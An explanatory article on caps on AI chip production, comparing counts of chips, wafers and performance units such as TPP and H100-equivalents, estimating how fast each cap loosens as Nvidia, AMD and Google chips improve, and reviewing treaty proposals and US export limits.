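# How caps on AI chip production loosen as hardware improves, and how to index them to performance

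## What a cap on AI chip production can count

A cap on AI chip production is a legal limit on how much AI hardware manufacturers may make in a given period, usually a year. AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of the work of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is the standard point of comparison. Developers need thousands of such chips to train a leading model, and very few companies can make them. Researchers who want governments to be able to slow AI development therefore see the factories as an obvious place to intervene.

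A regulator could cap the number of finished chips, the number of silicon wafers they are cut from, or their total computing power. Because chips improve, a cap of one million chips a year allows more computing power in its fifth year than in its first. How much a cap loosens in this way depends on which unit the regulator counts.

### From wafer to server

Production of an accelerator begins with a wafer start, when one blank silicon disc enters production at a chip factory, or fab. Almost all advanced accelerators start in fabs owned by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The fab builds many copies of the same circuit on the disc, which is then cut into individual pieces called dies. Some dies are faulty, and the share that work well enough to sell is called the yield.

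A working die still needs fast memory beside it. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then joins the memory and logic dies into a package using a process called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). The trade usually sells each package as one chip, even when it holds two or more compute dies. Server builders mount the packages in machines for data centres, with eight per machine in a common H100 design.

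A regulator could count production at any of these points, but most of the wafers at the start of the line are not for AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025, but over 90 percent of its CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM. A cap on wafer starts would therefore have to separate AI wafers from the much larger number meant for phones and other products, while at the packaging stage nearly everything is an accelerator.

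A count at one stage of production can be converted into an estimate for another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* works backwards from chip sales to wafers, packaging and memory, using a parts list for each chip and an assumed yield. A regulator who counted wafers could run the same calculation forwards to estimate chips, and the result would also depend on the assumed yield.

The effect of a cap also depends on which stage it counts, because a manufacturer can change the number of dies in each package. In an invented example, 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each and a yield of 80 percent give 48,000 working dies. With one die to a package, that is 48,000 chips. With two, it is 24,000 chips, each with twice the computing power, so the total computing power is the same. Switching to the larger package therefore gains the manufacturer nothing under a cap of 1,000 wafers, but under a cap of 48,000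 chips it doubles the computing power the manufacturer may ship, provided it can find another 1,000 wafers.

US law already puts a duty on firms at the fabrication and packaging stages, but only for exports. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, requires fabs and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre part. A firm can overcome the presumption with a datasheet from an approved designer, or with an attestation from the fab or an approved packaging firm that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The attesting firm may estimate the count by multiplying the area of the dies by the transistor density of the manufacturing process.

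### Operations, bits and Total Processing Performance

The usual measure of computing power is FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), the number of additions and multiplications a chip can do each second at its peak. The figure is hard to interpret without the number format, because a chip can store each number in 16 bits, or less precisely in 8 or 4, and it processes shorter numbers faster. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and about 1,979 trillion at 8.

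A limit in FLOP/s can vary by a factor of two if it doesn't specify the number format. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of eight proposals for AI agreements, includes one that would set a hard ceiling of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on processing speed. That is roughly 10,000 H100s if the operations are 16-bit, and 5,000 if they are 8-bit.

US export controls get round the problem by multiplying the speed by the bit length. The product is Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

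TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and datasheets count it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. For the H100, the formula gives 989 × 16, or 15,824, at 16 bits and 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, at 8 bits. When results differ between formats, the Bureau uses the highest. It counts only dense operations, not the faster "sparse" rates that manufacturers advertise for chips that can skip zeros in matrices containing many of them. For dense operations, the Bureau uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure, so an official can calculate TPP without testing the chip. In January 2026, the Bureau used the same definition in a new rule on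 sales to China.

The definition of TPP adds up the performance of all processing units "on the integrated circuit" and never mentions packages. The natural reading is that when a package holds several dies, their performance is added together. Two related provisions support this. The Bureau calculates performance density, a companion measure, by dividing TPP by the area of all the advanced logic dies, and it applies its transistor test to the final packaged circuit. A package with two H100-class dies would then have a TPP of about 31,700, but would still count as one chip under a cap on the number of chips.

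The H100-equivalent is a more intuitive version of the same idea. For its *AI Chip Sales* database, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that the major laboratories widely use that format, and it acknowledges that TPP would sometimes rank chips differently. The choice usually makes no difference, because halving the bit length usually doubles the speed and leaves the product of the two unchanged. Both measures are based on a chip's specifications, and its performance in actual use can fall well short of them.

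### The identity and the erosion rate

Whatever the regulator counts, the same identity holds:

compute admitted = quota × compute per counted item

The quota is a number in a legal text and stays where the drafters put it. The second factor belongs to the engineers. Its yearly growth is the erosion rate, the percentage by which the computing power that an unchanged quota admits goes up each year:

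erosion rate = (compute per item next year ÷ compute per item this year) − 1

At an illustrative erosion rate of 25 percent a year, a quota that allows one million H100-equivalents in its first year allows about 1.95 million after three years and 3.05 million after five. New chips arrive in generations, so the actual increase comes in steps, which a yearly rate smooths out. If the average chip doubles in performance over two years, the erosion rate is 41 percent a year rather than 50, because two successive increases of 41 percent make a doubling.

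The identity should use the average over everything manufacturers build under the quota. The best chip on the market may improve quickly while the average lags, or the average may jump because manufacturers have stopped making their smaller chips.

Quotas counted in packages and quotas counted in wafers erode for partly different reasons. Compute per package is the number of dies in the package times the compute per die. Compute per wafer is the number of working dies on the wafer times the compute per die. Better circuit design raises both, but putting more dies into each package raises only compute per package, and better yield raises only compute per wafer. There is no reason to expect the two rates to be equal, so an estimate for one cannot stand in for the other. If the quota is in TPP or H100-equivalents, compute per counted item is constant by definition and the erosion rate is zero.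 Useful capability that the measure doesn't count can still grow under such a quota (residual erosion).

All of this concerns production, which is a flow. What AI developers have at their disposal is a stock:

stock at year's end = stock at its start + the year's production − retirements

If a quota allows one million H100-class chips a year and each chip lasts five years, the stock made under the quota grows to five million chips and stays there. Without erosion, its combined computing power also levels off, at five million H100-equivalents. At an erosion rate of 25 percent, its computing power keeps growing by 25 percent a year for as long as the hardware keeps improving, and a regulator who counted only chips would miss that growth.

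In its own figures, Epoch AI adds up chips delivered without subtracting those retired. This is reasonable for now, because sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the world's AI computing power even if no chip ever wore out. It would work poorly under an effective cap, because with level production and a five-year chip life, the last two years of shipments would make up only two-fifths of the stock, and how quickly old chips are retired would matter a good deal.

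A production cap also does not apply to chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from Epoch AI's data that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

### Who has proposed a production cap

Few people have proposed caps on AI chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 survey compares eight proposals, all from 2024 or 2025, and two of them include such caps. The survey excludes papers that propose only one policy, so it would have left out a paper that proposed only a production cap. Its table of numerical thresholds has rows for the size of training runs and for processing speed, but none for chips made per year.

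The more explicit of the two is in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). Koopmanschap also co-wrote the survey. Countries would agree on what qualifies as a high-performance AI chip, by compute density, memory bandwidth or a benchmark score, and would then allocate quotas to their manufacturers under a licensing system. Each quota would be a number of chips, so a chip just over the qualifying line and one ten times as fast would each count as one. Manufacturers would also log every batch of wafers on a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would use to check reported output, but the cap would not apply to wafers.

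Al Ramiah and colleagues model their scheme on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's production quotas for controlled substances and OPEC's agreements on oil output. They do not discuss the fact that chips improve from year to year, while a gram of morphine or a barrel of crude oil stays the same. Governments could adjust the chip quotas in response to risk assessments, demand, geopolitical stability or stockpiles of hardware. The paper does not list improvements in the chips as a reason for adjustment, although nothing in the scheme would prevent a government from taking them into account.

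In an earlier paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues warn that lifting a quota may produce no extra chips for several years if fabs are already at capacity, since new ones take years and billions of dollars to build. They also consider an alternative, a compute reserve, in which a public authority buys chips as they are produced and resells them, or rents out time on them, at the pace it wants. The hardware improvements that loosen a quota would also weaken the reserve, because stored chips lose value as newer ones outperform them.

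### The MIRI draft agreement

The second proposal with a production cap is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and places AI chips under supervision.

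Under Article VI, new chips are monitored from fabrication through memory production, testing, packaging and assembly until they sit in a declared facility. Production stops where monitoring is not feasible. Paragraph 7 allows the treaty's Executive Council to limit the total annual production of AI chips to prevent "breakout", in which a country builds up surplus capacity, leaves the agreement and races to superintelligence before others can react. The limits should leave room to replace ageing chips and modestly expand approved uses.

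Scher and colleagues attach no unit to this limit, which leaves "replace" ambiguous. If it means one new chip for each old one, the stock gains computing power with every exchange, but if it means equal performance, the number of chips must fall. Article VIII of the draft partly addresses this by restricting research on the design of faster or more efficient AI chips and on advances in their fabrication. That restriction, which a production cap alone would lack, acts directly on compute per item and could in principle bring the erosion rate close to zero. But designs finished before the treaty would presumably still go into production, and the treaty's technical body could class some of the research as "controlled", meaning monitored but not forbidden.

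The draft is much more precise about sites. Any set of chips in one place, or joined by fast network links, that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is 253,184 TPP. A set with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount on 16 H100s, also exceeds the threshold. They calculate that 16 H100s running 8-bit operations at half their peak speed would need about a week for a training run of 10²² operations, the level at which the treaty requires monitoring, and two years for one of 10²⁴, the level at which it prohibits training. In 2025 the 16 chips cost around $500,000.

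Because this limit is in units of performance, better chips do not loosen it. By Epoch AI's conversion, a site can hold six of Google's TPUv7 chips within the limit, and a seventh would exceed it. Scher and colleagues still expect that the limit may have to be lowered, perhaps to 8 H100-equivalents. One reason is better software. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year, and no unit of hardware can account for that.

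The Director-General of the technical body can change the site limit or the training thresholds immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the Executive Council must approve the change after thirty days. This emergency procedure does not cover the annual production limit, which the Council must set by consensus. The Council at first consists of the United States and China. Without consensus, the old number stands. If the limit is set in chips or wafers, an unchanged number allows more computing power every year, so either government could secure the increase by refusing to agree to a cut.

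An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has nearly the same production monitoring and the same threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, which a footnote describes as twice the level the book calls clearly safe. It lacks the memory criterion and has no clause on total production. It would be easier to revise, because a fifteen-member council could approve changes by simple majority if it failed to reach consensus within 24 hours. Its notes on production monitoring mention a ban on all new AI chips, the one cap for which the unit makes no difference, as a fallback in case monitoring and smuggling prevention prove infeasible.

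No production cap on AI chips appears to be in force anywhere. The closest working examples are US export quotas, some of which are measured in TPP. *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, in its February 2025 text, allows shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single recipient, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau to half of what American customers have received. Quotas like these limit where chips go, so a manufacturer could double its output without breaching either one. Under the second, it could also export more to China if its American sales grew proportionally.

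## How fast a cap on chip units loosens

A cap on the number of chips loosens as fast as the average chip improves. Nobody publishes that rate. Manufacturers publish the peak speed of each model, and researchers have fitted trends to those speeds, but calculating the average for all chips shipped also requires sales figures. The rate also depends on what counts as a chip, which is less clear now that some Nvidia packages hold more than one compute die.

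### From the A100 to Rubin

Rubin, which Nvidia began shipping in the second half of 2026, has about forty times the TPP of the A100, Nvidia's best chip in 2020. The table shows the main Nvidia chips from the A100 to Rubin, along with one chip each from AMD and Google. The speeds are the manufacturers' ratings for dense operations, in the number format that gives the highest TPP.

| Chip | First shipped | Compute dies | Peak dense speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP |
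|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | June 2020 | 1 | 624 at 8 bits | 4,992 |
| Nvidia H100 | October 2022 | 1 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 |
| AMD MI325X | Late 2024 | 8 | 2,615 at 8 bits | 20,920 |
| Nvidia B200 | Late 2024 | 2 | 5,000 at 8 bits | 40,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | Mid-2025 | 2 | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | November 2025 (preview) | 2 | 4,614 at 8 bits | 36,912 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 2 | 50,000 at 4 bits | 200,000 |

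The dates for Nvidia's chips up to the B300 come from Epoch AI's notes on its sales estimates, and the TPUv7 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). The Rubin speed comes from Nvidia's March 2025 roadmap, as reported in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025). For the B200 and B300, the table uses the versions in Nvidia's rack systems, which are rated about 10 percent higher than the standalone chips. Patel and colleagues point out that Nvidia's headline figures are sparse speeds. Comparing a new chip's headline figure with an old chip's dense one would double the apparent improvement.

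The H100 followed the A100 after 28 months with 3.2 times its TPP, an increase of 64 percent a year. The B200 came a little over two years later with 2.5 times the TPP of the H100, or about 55 percent a year. Growth after the B200 depends on the number format. A rack of 72 B300s reaches 0.36 exaFLOPS at 8 bits, according to the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. That is 5,000 trillion operations per second for each chip, no faster than the B200, so the B300's whole gain in TPP is at 4 bits. Rubin more than triples the B300's 4-bit speed. TPP grew by just under 60 percent a year from the A100 to the B200, and by about 80 percent a year from the A100 to Rubin. Some of that difference comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which developers may not be able to use for everything.

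Chips on sale at the same time also differ widely in performance. AMD began shipping the MI325X within months of Nvidia's first B200s, and a cap on units would count the two chips equally even though the B200 has nearly twice the TPP.

### Two published trends

Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, put the growth in 16-bit performance at 36 percent a year. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that performance per chip in the leading AI supercomputers grew 60 percent a year. Over five years, the higher rate compounds to more than twice the growth of the lower one.

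Rahman's trend is for chip models and draws on Epoch AI's hardware dataset. Epoch AI explains that the dataset now covers more than 180 accelerators and takes their speeds from datasheets. Each model is one entry, regardless of how many units its maker sold. Pilz and colleagues instead fitted a trend to the performance of the chips in 57 supercomputers that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025.

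Pilz and colleagues cite a slightly later estimate of 38 percent for 16-bit chips in general, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 28 to 48 percent. The interval for their own figure, 50 to 70 percent, does not overlap with it, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. They attribute the gap to the largest machines mostly using leading chips, while the general trend describes average ones.

That can only be part of the reason. If the best chips were always, say, three times as fast as the average model, the two trends would be at different levels but rise at the same rate. For the rates to differ, either the best chips must have improved faster than the rest, or the builders of large machines must have switched to chips closer to the top of the range.

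Data from Pilz and colleagues give some support to the second possibility. The leading machine in January 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 of Nvidia's V100s, then the company's flagship. The leader in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 H100s and H200s and more than 50 times Summit's performance. Since Colossus had about seven times as many chips, performance per chip rose seven- or eightfold in just over six years, or a little under 40 percent a year. That is almost the same rate as Rahman's. The trend for the top ten may be faster partly because some early machines had weaker processors. One was China's Sunway OceanLight, whose chips serve mainly as general-purpose processors and which Pilz and colleagues hesitated to include.

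Both trends are also getting old, and neither includes Nvidia's Rubin chips. Rahman's dates from 2024, and the data in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* end in February 2025, when Nvidia had just begun to sell the B200 in quantity.

### The average chip shipped

Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates allow a more direct calculation. They give the number of each chip sold and its total in H100-equivalents. Dividing total H100-equivalents by the number of chips sold gives the performance of the average chip. The table does this for Nvidia and Google, whose figures go back furthest, and counts each B200 as 2.5 H100s.

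| Quarter | Best Nvidia chip (H100-equivalents) | Average Nvidia chip | Average Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Q4 2023 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Q3 2024 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Q4 2024 | 2.5 | 1.03 | 0.46 |

These figures are rough, since most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals span about a factor of two. Still, average chip performance clearly did not follow that of the best chip. Nvidia's average chip more than doubled in performance during 2023 as the H100 displaced the A100, even though its best chip stayed the same.

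The average speed of the chips Nvidia sold fell by about a fifth in the first nine months of 2024. US export controls had barred Nvidia from selling its better chips to China, so it made a weaker one for that market, the H20, with about 15 percent of the H100's 8-bit speed. By the third quarter, one in four chips Nvidia sold was an H20. The export controls would therefore have made a cap on the number of chips Nvidia produced tighter during those months. In the last quarter, the new B200 made up only a sixth of Nvidia's sales but brought the average back above its level of a year earlier.

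A yearly rate calculated from such figures depends heavily on the start and end dates. Nvidia's average chip improved by about 52 percent a year between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, but by only 6 percent in 2024. For Nvidia and Google together, the gain in 2024 was 36 percent, the same as Rahman's figure, but nearly all of it came in the final quarter.

The average performance of Google's chips has risen much faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which handles TPU production for Google, shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The average TPU therefore improved by about 21 percent in three months, to around 2.5 H100-equivalents.

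At the end of 2023 the average was 0.21. Google was then buying mostly the TPU v5e, a small chip with a fifth of the H100's speed, and has since moved to much larger ones. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the newer TPU 8i in its fiscal third quarter, and that its chief executive compares the chip's performance to Rubin's. If a cap had frozen the number of TPUs at the end of 2023, the computing power Google received each quarter could still have grown twelvefold by the third quarter of 2026, or nearly 150 percent a year.

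No company can keep that up, because the gain from replacing small chips with large ones ends once the small ones are gone. After that, a manufacturer's average can grow only as fast as its best chip improves. But a regulator who took the erosion rate from the best chips alone would have missed most of the growth at Google.

Nvidia's average TPP per chip will probably jump again soon. Nvidia has sold mostly B200s and B300s since mid-2025. Their successor, Rubin, has begun to ship, but Nvidia had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July 2026, according to Epoch AI. Past changes of generation took Nvidia about a year. The H100, counting its Chinese variant, the H800, went from first shipments to nearly all of Nvidia's sales in five quarters. Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300, rose from about a third of data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2025 to nearly 70 percent of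 data-centre computing revenue in the next. If Rubin replaces the B300 at a similar speed, each chip in Nvidia's share of a quota will have about 3.3 times the TPP. A legislator looking only at data from 2025 and early 2026 would have seen little sign of this increase.

### One million chips a year

Suppose governments fix production at one million chips a year when the average chip matches an H100, and never change that number. The table shows the computing power of each year's chips, in millions of H100-equivalents, at the two published rates.

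| Years since the cap began | At 36 percent a year | At 60 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 10.5 |

After five years, a million new chips would provide 4.7 times as much computing power as the original million if performance improves by 36 percent a year, and 10.5 times as much if it improves by 60 percent. Over the first five years of production, manufacturers would deliver a total of 10.1 million H100-equivalents at the lower rate or 15.8 million at the higher, compared with 5 million if chips had stopped improving.

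Small errors in the annual rate compound into large ones over five years. At 28 percent, the bottom of the interval for chips in general, the multiple after five years is 3.4. At 70 percent, the top of the interval for leading supercomputers, it is 14.2. If the average chip improved by 80 percent a year, the rate from the A100 to Rubin, the multiple would be 18.9.

For a cap drafted today, 36 percent looks too low. That estimate gives a rarely sold model the same weight as the H100. Nvidia's flagships have improved faster than that in both full generations since the A100. The average Nvidia chip also improved faster between 2022 and 2024, and the average TPU has improved much faster. Sixty percent is a better central guess, though it comes from years without a cap. A cap on units would give manufacturers a reason to make each chip larger, which could push the rate up.

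Even so, a fixed cap on units would slow the growth of computing power to between a half and a third of its present pace. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, it doubles every nine months and would grow 98-fold in five years. If the number of chips were frozen, it would double about every 18 months with chip performance rising 60 percent a year, and about every 27 months with performance rising 36 percent.

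### What counts as one chip

All of these figures count a finished package as one chip, but Nvidia sometimes counts each die as a GPU. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Epoch AI points out that he was counting the two dies in each package separately, so Nvidia had shipped three million packages. Nvidia could have argued for either number under a cap that didn't define "chip".

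How fast a cap loosens also depends on whether it counts packages or compute dies. The B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, but it has two compute dies, each only 1.26 times as fast as the H100's single die. Nvidia's move from the H100 to the B200 would have loosened a cap on packages by about 150 percent and a cap on compute dies by 26 percent. Most of the per-package improvement came from doubling the amount of silicon in each package.

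Rubin also has two compute dies, so its gain over the B300 is the same per chip and per die. Patel and colleagues attribute this gain to a finer manufacturing process, more electrical power, larger blocks of multipliers, and moving input and output circuits to separate dies, which frees perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the main die for computing. The planned gain from Rubin to its successor, Rubin Ultra, again comes from adding silicon. The March 2025 roadmap schedules Rubin Ultra for 2027, with four compute dies and 100,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. That gives a TPP of 400,000, exactly twice Rubin's, with twice the dies. Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to mount the dies on two separate interposers, the layers that carry the wiring between dies, within a single package. A manufacturer facing a cap would count that package as one chip, though an inspector might reasonably count it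 as two.

Product names don't settle what counts as a chip. Nvidia named its GB200 NVL72 rack after the 72 packages in it. At the March 2025 presentation it named the first Rubin rack NVL144 after its 144 dies, although that rack also has 72 packages. It has since gone back to NVL72. Patel and colleagues also reported a plan to sell a package with one compute die as the B300, the name Nvidia was already using for the package with two. Sixteen of the smaller packages would sit in pairs on eight modules, so the same server board would hold eight chips if the law counted modules and sixteen if it counted packages.

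Counting compute dies would account for the multiple dies in each Blackwell and Rubin Ultra package, but it would be unfair to AMD, which splits its processors into many smaller dies. An MI325X has eight compute dies, each with a TPP of about 2,600, while Rubin has two, each with a TPP of 100,000. Under a die cap, AMD would use four times as much quota per package as Nvidia for about a tenth of the performance, and would soon redesign its chips.

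Cerebras presents the opposite problem. It makes its processor from almost an entire wafer, without cutting it into dies. The current version, the WSE-3, is 46,225 square millimetres, about 57 times the area of the H100's die, yet by any ordinary definition it is one chip. It stores its working data on the processor and has no high-bandwidth memory, so a law that identified AI chips by that memory would not cover it.

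A drafter could handle all of these cases by counting silicon area, so that a package with four full-size dies counted as four units and a Cerebras wafer as more than fifty. This would remove the advantage of large packages, but it would also turn the unit cap into something close to a cap on wafers, which would still loosen as performance per square millimetre of silicon improved.

### The 75,000-chip plan and the GB300 tiers

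In early 2026 US officials considered two export limits that show how much the choice of unit matters. Hawkins and King reported for Bloomberg on 3 March, in *US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer*, that the Trump administration had discussed a plain unit cap of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese customer. AMD's MI325X would count towards the same cap. The H200 is an H100 with more memory and the same peak speed. Officials had earlier set an upper bound of one million chips for China as a whole. The per-customer cap would fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts, and it was less than half of what Alibaba and ByteDance had privately told Nvidia they wanted.

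Hawkins and King describe Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as having similar capabilities, but the MI325X has 32 percent more TPP. A company allowed 75,000 chips would receive 1.19 billion TPP if it bought only H200s, and 1.57 billion, equivalent to 99,000 H200s, if it bought only MI325Xs. A limit of 1.19 billion TPP would have allowed 75,000 H200s or about 56,800 MI325Xs.

New models could hardly have widened the gap further, because another rule limited the performance of each chip. Under the January 2026 policy on sales to China, officials consider applications case by case only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The MI325X is already just under the TPP limit. At that limit, 75,000 chips could not have exceeded 1.575 billion TPP in total, whereas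 the production quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose have no such ceiling.

The ceiling works only while governments leave it in place. Hawkins and King note that the H200 has six times the computing capability of the chips the administration had previously authorised for China. For the same number of chips, authorising the H200 allowed a larger increase in computing power than five years of improvement at 36 percent a year would.

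The second plan, a draft rule on AI chip exports to the whole world, became public two days later. Its lightest tier of review covered shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300s (the rack-system form of the B300) or, in Fudan University's account, chips with equivalent computing capacity. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) summarises the higher tiers from Reuters and Bloomberg. Foreign companies seeking up to 100,000 chips might need assurances between governments. US officials could inspect installations of around 200,000 chips, and above that number the host country would have to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

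The wording about equivalent capacity makes a large difference once a better chip arrives. By TPP, 1,000 GB300s equal 300 Rubins, so a buyer of 1,000 Rubins would have been well outside the lightest tier. If the tier had only counted chips, the same buyer would have been inside it with more than three times the computing power that the drafters had in mind. It is less certain that the higher tiers had the same wording, because TrendForce gives them only as numbers of chips.

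An equivalence clause must also specify a measure of performance, and the press accounts of the draft do not mention one. Measured by TPP, 1,000 GB300s match about 3,800 H100s, but measured by 8-bit performance they match only about 2,500. The name "GB300" is also ambiguous. Nvidia's GB300 systems pair one general-purpose processor with two GPU packages, so an order for 1,000 GB300 boards could contain 2,000 GPU packages. The reports refer to GB300 GPUs, which suggests that the officials meant packages.

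On 13 March, barely a week after the draft became public, the Office of Management and Budget, which had been coordinating the rule's review, listed it as withdrawn and gave no details. It is less clear what happened to the 75,000-chip limit. No published rule appears to contain it, but the Commerce Department could write the same number into individual export licences, which it keeps confidential.

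## How fast a cap on wafer starts loosens

A cap on wafer starts loosens only when chips deliver more performance per square millimetre of silicon or when the fab wastes less of each wafer. Doubling the silicon in each package, as Nvidia did with the B200, does not loosen it. For Nvidia's best chips since the A100, a wafer cap would have loosened by about 50 percent a year, compared with about 70 percent for a cap on units. Nearly all of the loosening under the wafer cap would have come in two jumps.

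### Compute per wafer

The computing power in one wafer is the product of three numbers:

compute per wafer = candidate dies per wafer × yield × compute per die

Geometry gives the first of them. Engineers commonly use this approximation, in which d is the diameter of the wafer and A the area of the die:

candidate dies ≈ π × d² ÷ (4 × A) − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The H100's die is about 814 square millimetres, so a 300 mm wafer holds 86.8 minus 23.4, or 63 whole dies. At a TPP of 15,832 each, they total about one million TPP before yield losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains its wafer estimates, also excludes a 3 mm strip at the edge, which lowers the count to about 60.

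Rubin's speed must be corrected before the same calculation can be applied to it. Nvidia's March 2025 roadmap listed 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which Patel and colleagues took to be the dense rate. Nvidia's later specifications for its Vera Rubin rack list 50,000 as the sparse rate. The dense rates are 35,000 trillion at 4 bits and 17,500 trillion at 8 bits, and both give a TPP of 140,000 rather than 200,000. This makes Rubin 28 times as powerful as the A100 instead of 40 times, and lowers the growth between them from about 80 percent a year to about 70 percent. Rubin is now 3.5 times as powerful as the B200 at both 4 and 8 bits, which also removes a doubt. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives the same ratio to Blackwell.

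All of Nvidia's recent compute dies are close to the reticle limit, the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each Rubin die at around 800 square millimetres. The number of candidate dies per wafer hardly changes from one chip to the next, so the table assumes 63 for every chip. The table's B200 and B300 figures are for the rack versions.

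| Chip | Process family | Compute dies per package | TPP per package | TPP per die | Million TPP per wafer, before yield losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 7 nm | 1 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 0.31 |
| H100 | 5 nm | 1 | 15,832 | 15,832 | 1.00 |
| B200 | 5 nm | 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 1.26 |
| B300 | 5 nm | 2 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 1.89 |
| Rubin | 3 nm | 2 | 140,000 | 70,000 | 4.41 |

The standalone B200 has a TPP of 36,000, which is 2.3 times that of an H100, but each of its two dies has only 14 percent more TPP than an H100. The rack version uses the same silicon and runs it at higher power. A manufacturer can therefore loosen a wafer cap a little after the wafer has left the fab, using only more electricity and cooling.

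Yield lowers all of these figures. Epoch AI puts it at 50 to 85 percent for advanced processes, and lower for larger dies, so a wafer of H100s provides between 0.5 and 0.85 million TPP. A fab that raises its yield from 60 to 80 percent gets a third more computing power from the same quota, though it can't keep making such gains for long. Patel and colleagues explain that Nvidia's yields are better than the size of its dies would suggest because it switches off faulty units and sells the rest of the die, which Google can't do as easily with the few, very large matrix units in its TPUs.

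### Silicon per package

An identity connects the two caps:

compute per package = compute per wafer × wafers per package

An H100 uses about one sixty-third of a wafer and a B200 about two, before yield losses. As long as yield holds steady, wafers per package grow exactly as fast as the area of silicon in the package, so the erosion rates differ by that factor and nothing else:

1 + unit erosion = (1 + wafer erosion) × (1 + growth in silicon per package)

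The next table applies this to Nvidia's best chips. It dates each one from its first shipment and takes September 2026 for Rubin.

| Step | Growth per year under a unit cap | Growth per year under a wafer cap |
|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 64% | 64% |
| H100 to B200 | 55% | 12% |
| B200 to Rubin | about 100% | about 100% |
| H100 to Rubin | 75% | 46% |
| A100 to Rubin | 70% | 53% |

In six years of Nvidia chips, a cap on chips and a cap on wafers would have loosened at different rates only once, when the package went from one compute die to two. From the A100 to the H100, and again from the B200 to Rubin, a regulator could have counted either chips or wafers with the same result. The doubling of silicon per package adds 12 percent a year to the loosening of a cap on chips if it is spread over the whole period since 2020, and 19 percent if it is spread over the years since the H100.

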